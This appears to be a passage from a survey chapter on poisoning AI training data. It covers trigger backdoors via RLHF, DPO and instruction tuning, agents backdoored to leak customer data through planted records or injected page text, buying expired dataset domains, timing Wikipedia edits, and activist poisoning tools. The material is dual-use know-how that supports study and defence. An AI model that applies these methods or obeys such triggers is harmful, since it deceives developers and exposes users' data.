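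### From comparisons to a reward model

Annotators usually compare two answers that a model wrote to the same prompt $x$. If they choose $y^+$ and reject $y^-$, the reward model's loss for that comparison is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score. Only the gap between the scores matters, so an annotator who picks the worse answer pushes the reward model in exactly the wrong direction.

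*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulates an annotator who asks for something harmful, adds a secret trigger word to the prompt, and picks the more harmful answer. The attacker wants the chatbot to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger but refuse other harmful requests as usual. Rando and Tramèr used 42,537 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which the same annotator wrote each prompt and judged the answers. They picked comparisons at random, added the trigger to the prompts, and swapped the labels.

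With 212 poisoned comparisons (0.5%), the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger fell from 73% to 43%. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the safer answer the higher score. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary test would not have detected the attack. Filtering out harmful prompts wouldn't be a practical defense, because the developer needs them to teach the model to refuse.

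### From the reward model to the chatbot

Corrupting the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The trigger worked on the finished chatbot only when they had poisoned 5% of the comparisons, or about 2,100. At 4%, the chatbot still behaved safely, although the reward model was almost as badly corrupted as at 5% (30% accuracy, compared with 28%).

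One reason is that the attacker no longer chooses the answers. PPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if the chatbot writes one. Suppose a batch has 1,000 prompts, and the chatbot, which has already trained on mostly harmless answers, gives a harmful one 5% of the time. At a poison rate of 0.5%, five prompts contain the trigger, so a rewarded harmful answer turns up about once in four batches. At a poison rate of 5%, 50 prompts contain it, and each batch has an average of two or three rewarded harmful answers.

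The size of the reward also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure it. PPO penalises the chatbot for drifting away from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible chatbot gives each answer with a probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the harmful answer scores higher than the safe one by $\Delta$, its odds against the safe one grow by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If the harmful answer starts at 1% and the safe one at 99%, a gap of $2\beta$ raises the harmful answer to only 7%, while a gap of $6\beta$ raises it to 80%. Reward models with these two gaps would look equally corrupted in an accuracy test. Rando and Tramèr found that the gap in favour of harmful answers widened as they added poison.

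A lower poisoning rate of 3% was enough if PPO training made two passes over the prompts, or if the attacker poisoned only prompts on one harmful topic, though this narrower attack worked poorly on other topics. Choosing the most harmful conversations in the whole dataset to poison gave the attacker little advantage.

The attack also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO, which exposes the chatbot to the trigger during training. Rando and Tramèr mention a possible safeguard in which one annotator writes the prompt and another compares the answers. A lone attacker could then insert the trigger or choose the label, but not both.

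### When later training strengthens the attack

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, used an attack without a trigger, meant to make a chatbot mention a certain company or group, favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user asks about. They had a language model work the name into good existing answers, and labelled the results as better than answers that annotators had rejected. They added other pairs to train the reward model to give lower scores to mentions with the wrong sentiment.

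They added 2,000 such pairs to 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness (4.6%), and 3,500 to 349,000 comparisons based on Reddit votes (1%). Reward models trained on the poisoned Anthropic data scored the attacker's answer above people's original choice 80% of the time for unfavourable mentions and 95% for favourable ones. A clean reward model did so 14% and 31% of the time.

The chatbot then went through three rounds of best-of-N sampling (also called rejection sampling, which Meta uses), with 32 answers to each prompt. The researchers tested 24 cases, combining six names, two sentiments and two datasets. In 18 of them, the mentions the attacker wanted became more common with each round and ended up in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. Favourable mentions reached 95% or more in ten of twelve cases, but unfavourable ones were harder to produce.

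Best-of-N can amplify a rare behaviour very quickly. If a chatbot mentions the name in 5.3% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 32 answers mentions it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.053)^{32} \approx 0.82$$

A reward model that always picks an answer containing the name would put the name into 82% of the next round's training data. If only 0.1% of the chatbot's answers contain the name at the start, the figure is only 3%. In the experiments, the attack succeeded every time the starting rate was above 5.3%. The rate was often that high because the researchers had also put the attacker's answers into the data for the earlier fine-tuning.

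When Baumgärtner and colleagues scored the same chatbots' answers with a clean reward model, it picked few answers with an unwanted mention until most of the answers contained one. They therefore recommend taking the data for fine-tuning and for the reward model from different sources. They also concede that the attack can be too strong to stay hidden, since people would soon notice a chatbot that brought up a soft drink in nearly every answer.

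The dependence between the two stages is even clearer in newer models. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion. They first poisoned 90 examples, or 2% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then complied with more than 90% of new harmful requests that contained the phrase. (Rando and Tramèr had found that poisoned fine-tuning alone did not carry over to new prompts in Llama 2, though they used different data.) Preference training on clean data then brought the success rate close to zero.

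But part of the backdoor remained. On the smallest Qwen3 model, poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons also failed when the fine-tuning data were clean. The trigger worked when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both datasets, probably because the poisoned fine-tuning makes the chatbot write enough harmful answers for the poisoned reward model to reinforce. A developer who tested each dataset separately would wrongly conclude that neither was dangerous. Rando and Tramèr reported that their attack did not need poisoned fine-tuning data, so the 5% threshold from 2023 may not hold for other models and settings.

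### Training directly on comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. A poisoned pair already contains the harmful answer, so training can make that answer more likely without the chatbot having to write it first. DPO should therefore need less poison than PPO.

The evidence for this was mixed in 2024. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) repeated the trigger attack with DPO on three models of about 7 billion parameters. They needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data, as with PPO, when they picked pairs at random, but only 0.5% when they chose them carefully.

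To choose which pairs to poison, they first trained a model on the clean data, then picked the pairs for which this training had most widened the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. DPO gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is that gap, so pairs the model already gets right have little effect on training. A pair with a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.05. Once the attacker swaps its labels, the gap becomes −3 and the weight 0.95, so the pair has about 20 times as much influence. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the answers of a poisoned Llama 2 model after five passes through the data.

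| Poison rate | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Corrupting selected pairs making up 0.5% of the data did as much damage as corrupting a random 4%. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists this kind of selection because it trains in two stages. However, few real attackers could select pairs this way. They would need a copy of the whole dataset and the freedom to alter any item in it, while an annotator can corrupt only the pairs they are given. The best pairs to corrupt also differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Without a trigger, even selected pairs had to make up 25% of the data.

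Sanderson and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2026. On the smallest Qwen3 model, random poisoned pairs reached a 100% success rate with DPO at a 2% poison rate, while a 5% rate was not enough when the poison had to pass through a reward model. If the attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the refusals used for fine-tuning, a poison rate of 1% or less was enough with DPO. This is good evidence that DPO is easier to poison, at least for one small model and one kind of attack.

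Theory suggests the advantage depends on what the attacker wants. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add. Their results suggest that the further the attacker's target is from the starting model, the more DPO holds the model back compared with training through a reward model. They studied simple mathematical models and an attacker who can construct any pairs the attack requires, so the result may not apply to large networks. But it is consistent with *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, in which models learned the poisoned preferences but applied them much less to new prompts. Complying with a harmful request may be an easier target, since pretrained models can often already do it.

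### How much the results vary between models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same DPO attacks on 22 models. In one attack, they poisoned a random 3% of Anthropic's comparisons. They added an ordinary question to the end of each poisoned prompt as the trigger, and had a language model insert the name of a brand or a political topic into the preferred answer. On average across four names, the trigger increased the share of answers that mentioned the name by anywhere from less than 1 percentage point (Yi 1.5 with 9 billion parameters) to 82 points (Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion).

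Model size did not explain the difference. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 percentage points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Yi family, the larger model was more resistant. The choice of trigger mattered at least as much. The ordinary question raised Llama 3's mentions of the carmaker Tesla by only 6 points, but an out-of-place command word raised them by 97. A model that looks robust in this benchmark may just be hard to poison with the ordinary question.

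Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5%, and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with it. For Llama 3 and Tesla, each extra percentage point of poison multiplied mentions by about four. On the same curve, a poison rate of 0.1% increases mentions by only 15%, from a starting rate well below 1%. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially.

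In a second attack, they swapped the better and worse answers in 5% of another dataset. With the trigger present, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but their honesty scores fell by at most 12. Changing the tuning method helped only a little. In a similar test on Llama 2, the average drop was 30 points with DPO, 29 with a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels, and 23 with IPO, a variant less prone to overfitting.

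That version assumes that labels are wrong at random, but an attacker chooses which labels to flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) describes this as a gap in earlier defences and proposes defences against an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels. Filtering the data has not worked well either. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three methods developed for images, which identify poisoned items by their unusual internal representations, gradients or losses. None found most of the poison. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught 60% of the poisoned pairs that had been deliberately selected, but missed most of those chosen at random.

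### Example answers for instruction tuning

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many kinds of task, each with a written instruction and an example answer. The model learns to imitate these answers directly, so a contributor who writes them can influence it without a preference comparison or a reward model.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tried to make a model judge any text that mentions a chosen name as positive. They added 100 poisoned examples (roughly 2%) to about 5,000 clean ones. Each poisoned example was a negative text about the name, labeled "positive". They preferred texts that repeated the name and that another model confidently rated as negative, because those should have the strongest effect on training. A model with 3 billion parameters then misjudged an average of 93% of negative texts that mentioned the name,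 across 13 tasks that were not in its training data.

The attack also worked with correctly labeled examples, which a reviewer checking only the labels would have accepted. For this version, the researchers used positive texts that the other model wrongly rated as negative, such as faint praise. The error rate was 56% with 100 of these texts and 78% with 400.

In a more ambitious attack, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task whose text mentions the name. The variety of the poisoned examples mattered more than their number. With 756 poisoned examples in only two training tasks, performance on new tasks dropped by 11 points, barely more than the 8 points for a clean model. When the same number was spread over 36 tasks, performance dropped by 43 to 46 points. An outsider who contributes to a single dataset would therefore find this attack difficult, even with hundreds of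 examples.

Larger models were easier to poison in the first attack, but the largest was the most resistant in the second. Two simple defences helped. Removing the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss eliminated half the poisoned examples, and after retraining the error rate fell from 93% to 35%. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut it to 21%, because the model learned the clean examples sooner than the poisoned ones. The two defences lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.0% and 4.5% respectively.

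### Inserting content without a trigger

The attack in *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) needs no trigger phrase because the task itself sets it off. For example, the attacker might want the model to mention a certain country whenever someone asks for a poem. Sun and colleagues added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including two from the Qwen3 family. Across all variants of the poem attack, an average of 39% of the poems contained the attacker's content. With the most effective variant for each model, the rate was above 70% in 11 of the 12 models. The content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

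Putting a fixed word into each poisoned poem five times instead of once raised the success rate from 26% to 58%. The attacker could also teach models a category from a few examples. Models trained on poisoned poems containing seven different years used an average of 39 different years. This failed with people's names, where models mostly repeated the few from the poisoned data. Longer outputs were harder to poison, with average success rates of 22% and 12% on two story-writing tasks.

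A real attacker would probably need more than ten examples. The clean examples all came from other tasks, so there were no clean poems to offset the poisoned ones. A developer who wanted a model to write poems would include many clean poems, and the attacker's examples would have to outweigh them.

The training method mattered even more. The main results come from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. When Sun and colleagues updated all the model's parameters instead, the average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% for LoRA. They think that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison. But their LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher, and Wan and colleagues had found that cutting the learning rate tenfold reduced attack success from 93% to 30%. The learning rate could therefore account for much of the difference. Training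 the model to predict the instructions as well as the answers also had a large effect, cutting the success rate from 39% to 18%.

### Records of agents at work

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as browsing websites or calling software tools. Developers train agents on records of what an agent saw and did at each step. Because paying people to produce these records is expensive, developers often have a strong "teacher" model collect them and then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on them. An attacker can therefore tamper with the records or with the places where the teacher collects them.

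Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested both. Their attacker wants the student to send private user information to an outside server when a trigger appears in a page or a tool's output. They used one benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and another of tasks on websites.

| What the attacker tampered with | Tasks | Poisoned records | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
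| Records | Shop | 40, added to 4,000 | 0% |
| Records | Shop | 80, added to 4,000 | 1% |
| Records | Shop | 100, added to 4,000 | 97% |
| Records | Websites | 225, added to 45,000 | Just above 0% |
| Records | Websites | 454, added to 45,000 | 99% |
| Collection environment | Shop | 200 of 4,000 | 100% |
| Collection environment | Websites | 1,242 of 54,000 | 92% |

An attacker has to act as a data provider to poison the records directly. The attack's success rate on the shop tasks rose from 1% with 80 poisoned records to 97% with 100. The website dataset was about eleven times larger, but the attack needed only a few times as many poisoned records there. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones, so tests of task performance would not have revealed the attack. With 200 poisoned shop records, the success rate was also above 99% for models with 14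 and 32 billion parameters.

On the websites, at a poison rate of 5%, a trigger made of natural-sounding text worked 98% of the time, while a long string of random identifiers worked 8% of the time. In *PoisonBench*, by contrast, phrases that didn't fit the context worked best. Those phrases were short and made up mostly of ordinary words, which may be why models learned them so easily.

An attacker who tampers with the environment hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, without touching the dataset. The teacher follows those instructions while it collects records, and the developer then trains the student on a record in which an agent reads the hidden text and leaks the data. In the website experiment, other models screened the records for quality before training, but enough poisoned ones got through for the attack to work.

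The hidden text also served as the trigger, so it had to appear again for the attack to work. Because this resembles ordinary prompt injection, Boisvert and colleagues tested the same text on students without the poisoned training. It worked 17% of the time on the shop tasks and 41% on the websites. Poisoned training raised those rates to 100% and 92%. The experiments don't show how many pages or tools an attacker would have to control to corrupt 2% to 5% of the records. A teacher that resisted prompt injection better would also produce fewer poisoned records.

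Four safety classifiers each caught less than 8% of the directly poisoned records. One also flagged more than half of the harmless shop records, because they contained addresses and card numbers. When the poison came from the environment, the hidden instructions were still in the record, and one classifier caught 69% of the poisoned website records with no false alarms. That would still leave nearly 400 poisoned records undetected, more than the 225 at which direct poisoning began to have an effect.

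Further training did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues put a poisoned agent through reinforcement learning on clean shop tasks. They rewarded it only for completing each task, so it could leak a customer's data and still earn the reward. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, switched off a backdoor with clean preference training that taught the model to avoid the same kind of harmful answer the backdoor produced.

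## How public content gets into scraped training sets

A contractor gives training examples directly to the developer, but a web page, a picture or a program must first be collected by a crawler and pass filters. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that hundreds of papers had assumed the attacker could alter the training set. They found two ways to do so that depend much less on luck. An attacker can buy web domains that a dataset still points to, or edit Wikipedia just before it publishes a copy of itself.

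### What happens to a posted page

A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers start from the regular snapshots of the web published by the non-profit Common Crawl, then process the raw pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists the processing steps as text extraction, language identification, deduplication and quality filtering. Any of these steps can remove planted content.

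| Step | What the software does | How planted content drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Saves the pages it reaches | The crawler never visits, or visits before the content is there |
| Text extraction | Strips out menus, scripts and layout | Comments, sidebars and hidden text may go too |
| Language identification | Keeps pages in the languages the developer wants | Gibberish may not count as any language |
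| Deduplication | Keeps one copy of repeated text | A thousand identical posts may become one |
| Quality filtering | Discards spam and unnatural text | Odd strings and random words score badly |

Suppose someone posts the same false claim in 1,000 comment sections. The crawler visits 400 of those pages, and the extraction software keeps the comments on 100 of them. Software that removes repeated passages could cut these to a single copy, while software that compares only whole pages would keep all 100. If the attacker words each comment differently, all 100 reach the quality filter, and perhaps 50 pass. That is far fewer than the 250 documents that were enough to poison the models in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

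*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tracks what happens to poisoned text during extraction and filtering after outsiders add it to ordinary websites. Earlier work had not followed poisoned text through these steps. The paper also reports that less conspicuous ways of writing the planted text still worked at 0.1% of the training tokens. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, that is 10 billion tokens, so this result is better evidence about which forms of text work than about what one person could achieve by posting comments.

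The Stack, a dataset for training code models, holds 3 terabytes of code from 30 million repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who publishes repositories, offers changes to popular projects or posts snippets on programming forums. The attacker can also inflate a repository's stars, which work like "likes", so that more people use the code.

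Automatic clean-up can remove some triggers from code, such as unusual spacing or lines that never run. Ye and colleagues therefore used triggers that are valid but rare ways of writing ordinary code, such as one kind of loop where most programmers would use another. Their attacks often succeeded more than 93% of the time at a poison rate of 5%. Using a language model to rewrite the code in a standard style disrupted about 63% of these triggers, compared with 97% of the older kinds. But 5% of The Stack would be 150 gigabytes of code, so the attack is a more realistic threat to small datasets.

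### Buying domains that a dataset points to

Maintainers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves, because of copyright, privacy and storage costs. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses, each with a caption. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. If the owner of a domain has stopped paying for it by then, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the same address.

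Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later developer see different content. The attacker doesn't need to get past the filters the maintainer used to build the list, since the address is already on it.

To measure the risk, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it, and checked whether it was for sale. They later added three newer datasets. The last column below shows the share an attacker could buy multiplied by the size of the dataset.

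| Dataset | Released | Data on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Approximate number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | At least 0.02% | 55,000 |

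Older datasets tend to have a larger share of expired domains, but an attacker can get far more images for the same money in the large recent ones. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because it had taken nearly a year to collect. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year.

The attack reaches only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged the requests, returning only "not found" errors. They counted a download only if one computer requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

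The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list, but this turned out to matter little. The researchers searched LAION-400M for suitable captions whose images were on domains they could buy for a total of $1,000. They replaced 1,000 of those images in their own copy of the dataset, a poison rate of 0.00025%, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the label they wanted 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as pornographic or otherwise unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

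"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found no sign that anyone had used the attack. In CC-3M, only one domain had both a new owner and visibly different images, and it was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, but none of the domains the researchers checked looked malicious. They could inspect only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images, so they could have missed a small attack.

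### Why checking the images is expensive

The researchers recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file changes the code. The developer's software computes the hash again after downloading and discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now publish such hashes, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

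The check stops the attack for developers who use it, but it discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would discard about 62% of the images that were still available. A looser hash that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same hash as the original.

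So the attack remains possible against anyone who skips the check or uses a dataset without hashes. Falcon RefinedWeb and two other datasets released after the researchers first published their warning had no hashes. Even a strict check can't help if the image was already poisoned when the maintainer computed its hash.

Common Crawl needs a different solution because it has no trusted original to compare a page with, and legitimate pages change often. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could trust an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites. Deduplication usually discards such repetition, so developers would have to count the copies before removing them.

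### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Volunteers often undo malicious edits to Wikipedia within minutes, so a badly timed edit will rarely get into a training set. But developers normally train on downloadable snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, published by Wikimedia, the organisation behind it. If a false edit is live when Wikimedia copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the site soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to get into a snapshot.

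In 2022, Wikimedia made snapshots of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day, with several programs copying the articles in a fixed order and at a similar speed each time. So an article copied five hours into one run would be copied about five hours into the next. The researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes, though they knew the true times only approximately.

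An attacker has to avoid editing too late, after the copy, or too early, which gives volunteers time to undo the edit. For an edit made $a$ minutes after the predicted time $\hat t_i$ (before it, if $a$ is negative), the researchers estimated the share of edits that would get into the snapshot as

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\big(1-p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}})\big)\big(1-\mathbb{1}[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\text{low}}]\big)$$

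Here $D$ is the set of articles, and $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$ are the earliest and latest times at which Wikimedia could have copied article $i$. The last factor is 0 if the edit comes after the earliest time and 1 otherwise. The term $p_{\text{rev}}$ is the probability that a volunteer undoes the edit before the latest time. If Wikimedia copied an article between 2:00 and 3:00, an edit at 1:45 is early enough, but it has to survive 75 minutes.

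With the best choice of $a$, the estimate was 6.5% of articles. The timing assumptions are cautious, and an attacker could also try the same article repeatedly. But the estimate doesn't account for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on anyone making false edits on such a scale. It is more informative for a handful of chosen articles than for the whole encyclopedia. The researchers worked from past edits and changed nothing on Wikipedia.

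They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found 22 of them easier to poison than English, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. The effect of a successful edit also depends on how much of the training set comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words for BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and broader dataset.

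The researchers proposed two changes:

- Copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. If volunteers take 2.5 hours to catch a false edit, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single edit at a random time.
- Hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before publishing it. By the researchers' estimate, this would catch 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually undo, compared with 50% after five minutes.

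Both depend on someone noticing the edit, so they would work less well for quiet articles and for languages with few volunteers.

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness and has since changed its snapshots for other reasons. In January 2026 it dropped the mid-month copy and started publishing files from a new system that it considers more stable, according to a page on its public task tracker (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). The new files draw on a table of current articles that Wikimedia updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, 2025). The timing method from 2022 therefore probably doesn't work on them unchanged, and the 6.5% estimate shouldn't be applied to them. But a false edit that is live when the table updates could presumably still get in. Wikimedia also still publishes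 the old export of articles, now once a month, which gives attackers fewer chances to poison it but doesn't necessarily make each attempt harder.

Some developers may not use the public snapshots. Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikimedia's commercial data service, lets customers collect articles on their own schedule, which an outsider would find hard to predict. In April 2026, its records from Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers edit, also began to include data on how likely an edit is to be undone. A developer could use this data to leave out doubtful entries.

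### Altered art and buggy code

Several groups have openly tried to poison AI models through public content. Nightshade, a free program from researchers at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a picture before an artist posts it. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the features a model computes from it resemble those of something else, such as a cat. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures captioned "dog" may start to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. This is a clean-label attack, similar in principle to the feature collision attack on classifiers.

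The Nightshade paper reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what an image generator drew for one prompt. However, the researchers trained the generator on those pictures themselves, so the result doesn't show that artists have changed a commercial product.

An artist can also replace pictures already on their own website with altered versions, which is split-view poisoning without having to buy a domain. A developer who checks hashes would discard the altered pictures, which would also suit an artist who mainly wants to stay out of the training set.

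Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, is meant to make models worse in general. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reports that it offers website owners links to hide in their pages that lead crawlers to a practically endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore adds that nobody knew at the time how many sites would take part, or whether AI companies could easily filter out the code.

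Opponents of AI disagree about whether poisoned content gets through the filters for pretraining data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined online discussions of poisoning tools and of tarpits, which are programs that trap crawlers in an endless series of generated pages. In 11 threads people asserted that the output gets through the filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. The paper was also the first to follow the output of Poison Fountain and two tarpits, Iocaine and Nepenthes, from the source to a training set.

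Where a dataset gets its code also matters. StarCoder2, an open code model, relies on files from repositories, so links hidden in web pages would not bring Poison Fountain's code into its training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* therefore tests whether the code would pass StarCoder2's filters if someone uploaded it to public repositories. Passing the filters would not show that the code damages a model. Its bugs don't seem to target any one behaviour, which makes them more like the random errors that networks tolerate well than like a backdoor. Poison Fountain's feed is also public, so developers can collect samples and train a filter to recognise them.

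### False stories that chatbots found by searching

In other cases, people got chatbots to repeat a false story. Most of the evidence suggests that the chatbots found the story through search, although press reports described this as poisoned training. A chatbot with search can repeat a claim from a new page within hours, while a change from training would normally take months to appear. The clearest test is to ask the same model with search switched off.

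Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a BBC reporter who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI search summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude was not. The companies could not have trained and released new models that quickly. When the reporter added a line saying that the article was not satire, the chatbots seemed to give it more weight for a while. They were evidently reading the current version of the page, so the case is evidence about search rather than training, despite Schneier's headline.

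The same is true of a hoax from the Reddit group r/poisonai. Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after a bite from the vice president. Dellinger (2026) reported on 25 June, in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, that DuckDuckGo's AI search summaries had repeated the story. DuckDuckGo uses ready-made models from companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, so it was probably feeding them search results that contained the hoax.

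AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes the model as having "absorbed and regurgitated" the story, which sounds like training. But it also reports that the answer appears to have been corrected by August. The group had 46,000 followers by then, and Reddit said it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the posts were clearly satire.

The posts could still enter a later training set, since developers value Reddit's conversations. A developer could exclude r/poisonai by name, but copies on other sites would be harder to find. Most news reports about the hoax would do little harm in training because they explain that it is false.

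States and their supporters have more resources. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a report for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, discusses the Pravda network, a group of propaganda outlets linked to Russia. The network has placed manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia, where it "may later be scraped" into training data or turn up in a chatbot's search results. This shows that there is an opportunity to poison training, but not that the content has changed a model. If an edit citing a propaganda site stays up for months, it can get into a snapshot without careful timing.

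Hershkovitz also lists the 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION among prominent real-world cases of poisoning. Carlini and colleagues showed that these attacks were feasible but poisoned only their own copy of a dataset.

To show that a propaganda network had poisoned training, researchers would need to find its claims in a model's answers with search switched off and rule out other sources for them. Ordinary news sites often repeat propaganda to report on or refute it, so a model may repeat a false story without having been trained on the site where it originated.

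### The case for poisoning, and the harm to users

The people behind these attempts give different reasons. Poison Fountain's members say on their website that they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One member described the project as a weapon, arguing that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world. According to *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben* (Schurter, 2026), the Reddit users behind the Trump hoax wanted to draw attention to AI's problems.

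Artists' narrower complaint is that companies train on their work without permission. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, suggests that data poisoning may be a good response when the moral rights of artists and users are intruded on. He compares it to make-up patterns that stop facial recognition systems from identifying protesters.

Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) places poisoning in a tradition of civil disobedience and sabotage, from the Alabama bus boycott to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls. The hotel example also illustrates the main objection to poisoning, which is that it harms bystanders, in this case the guests. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage" if chatbots become less reliable.

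How much this objection counts against a project depends on what the project poisons. If a company leaves Nightshade's pictures out of its training set, the pictures don't harm its users, and the artist gets what they wanted. Poison Fountain has no work of its own to protect and succeeds only if models get worse. If that happened, the company might notice and retrain the model, but someone who had already copied a faulty program from the model could keep using it without knowing about the fault. The false stories on Reddit can mislead people even if no model trains on them, as happened to people who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead.

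## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

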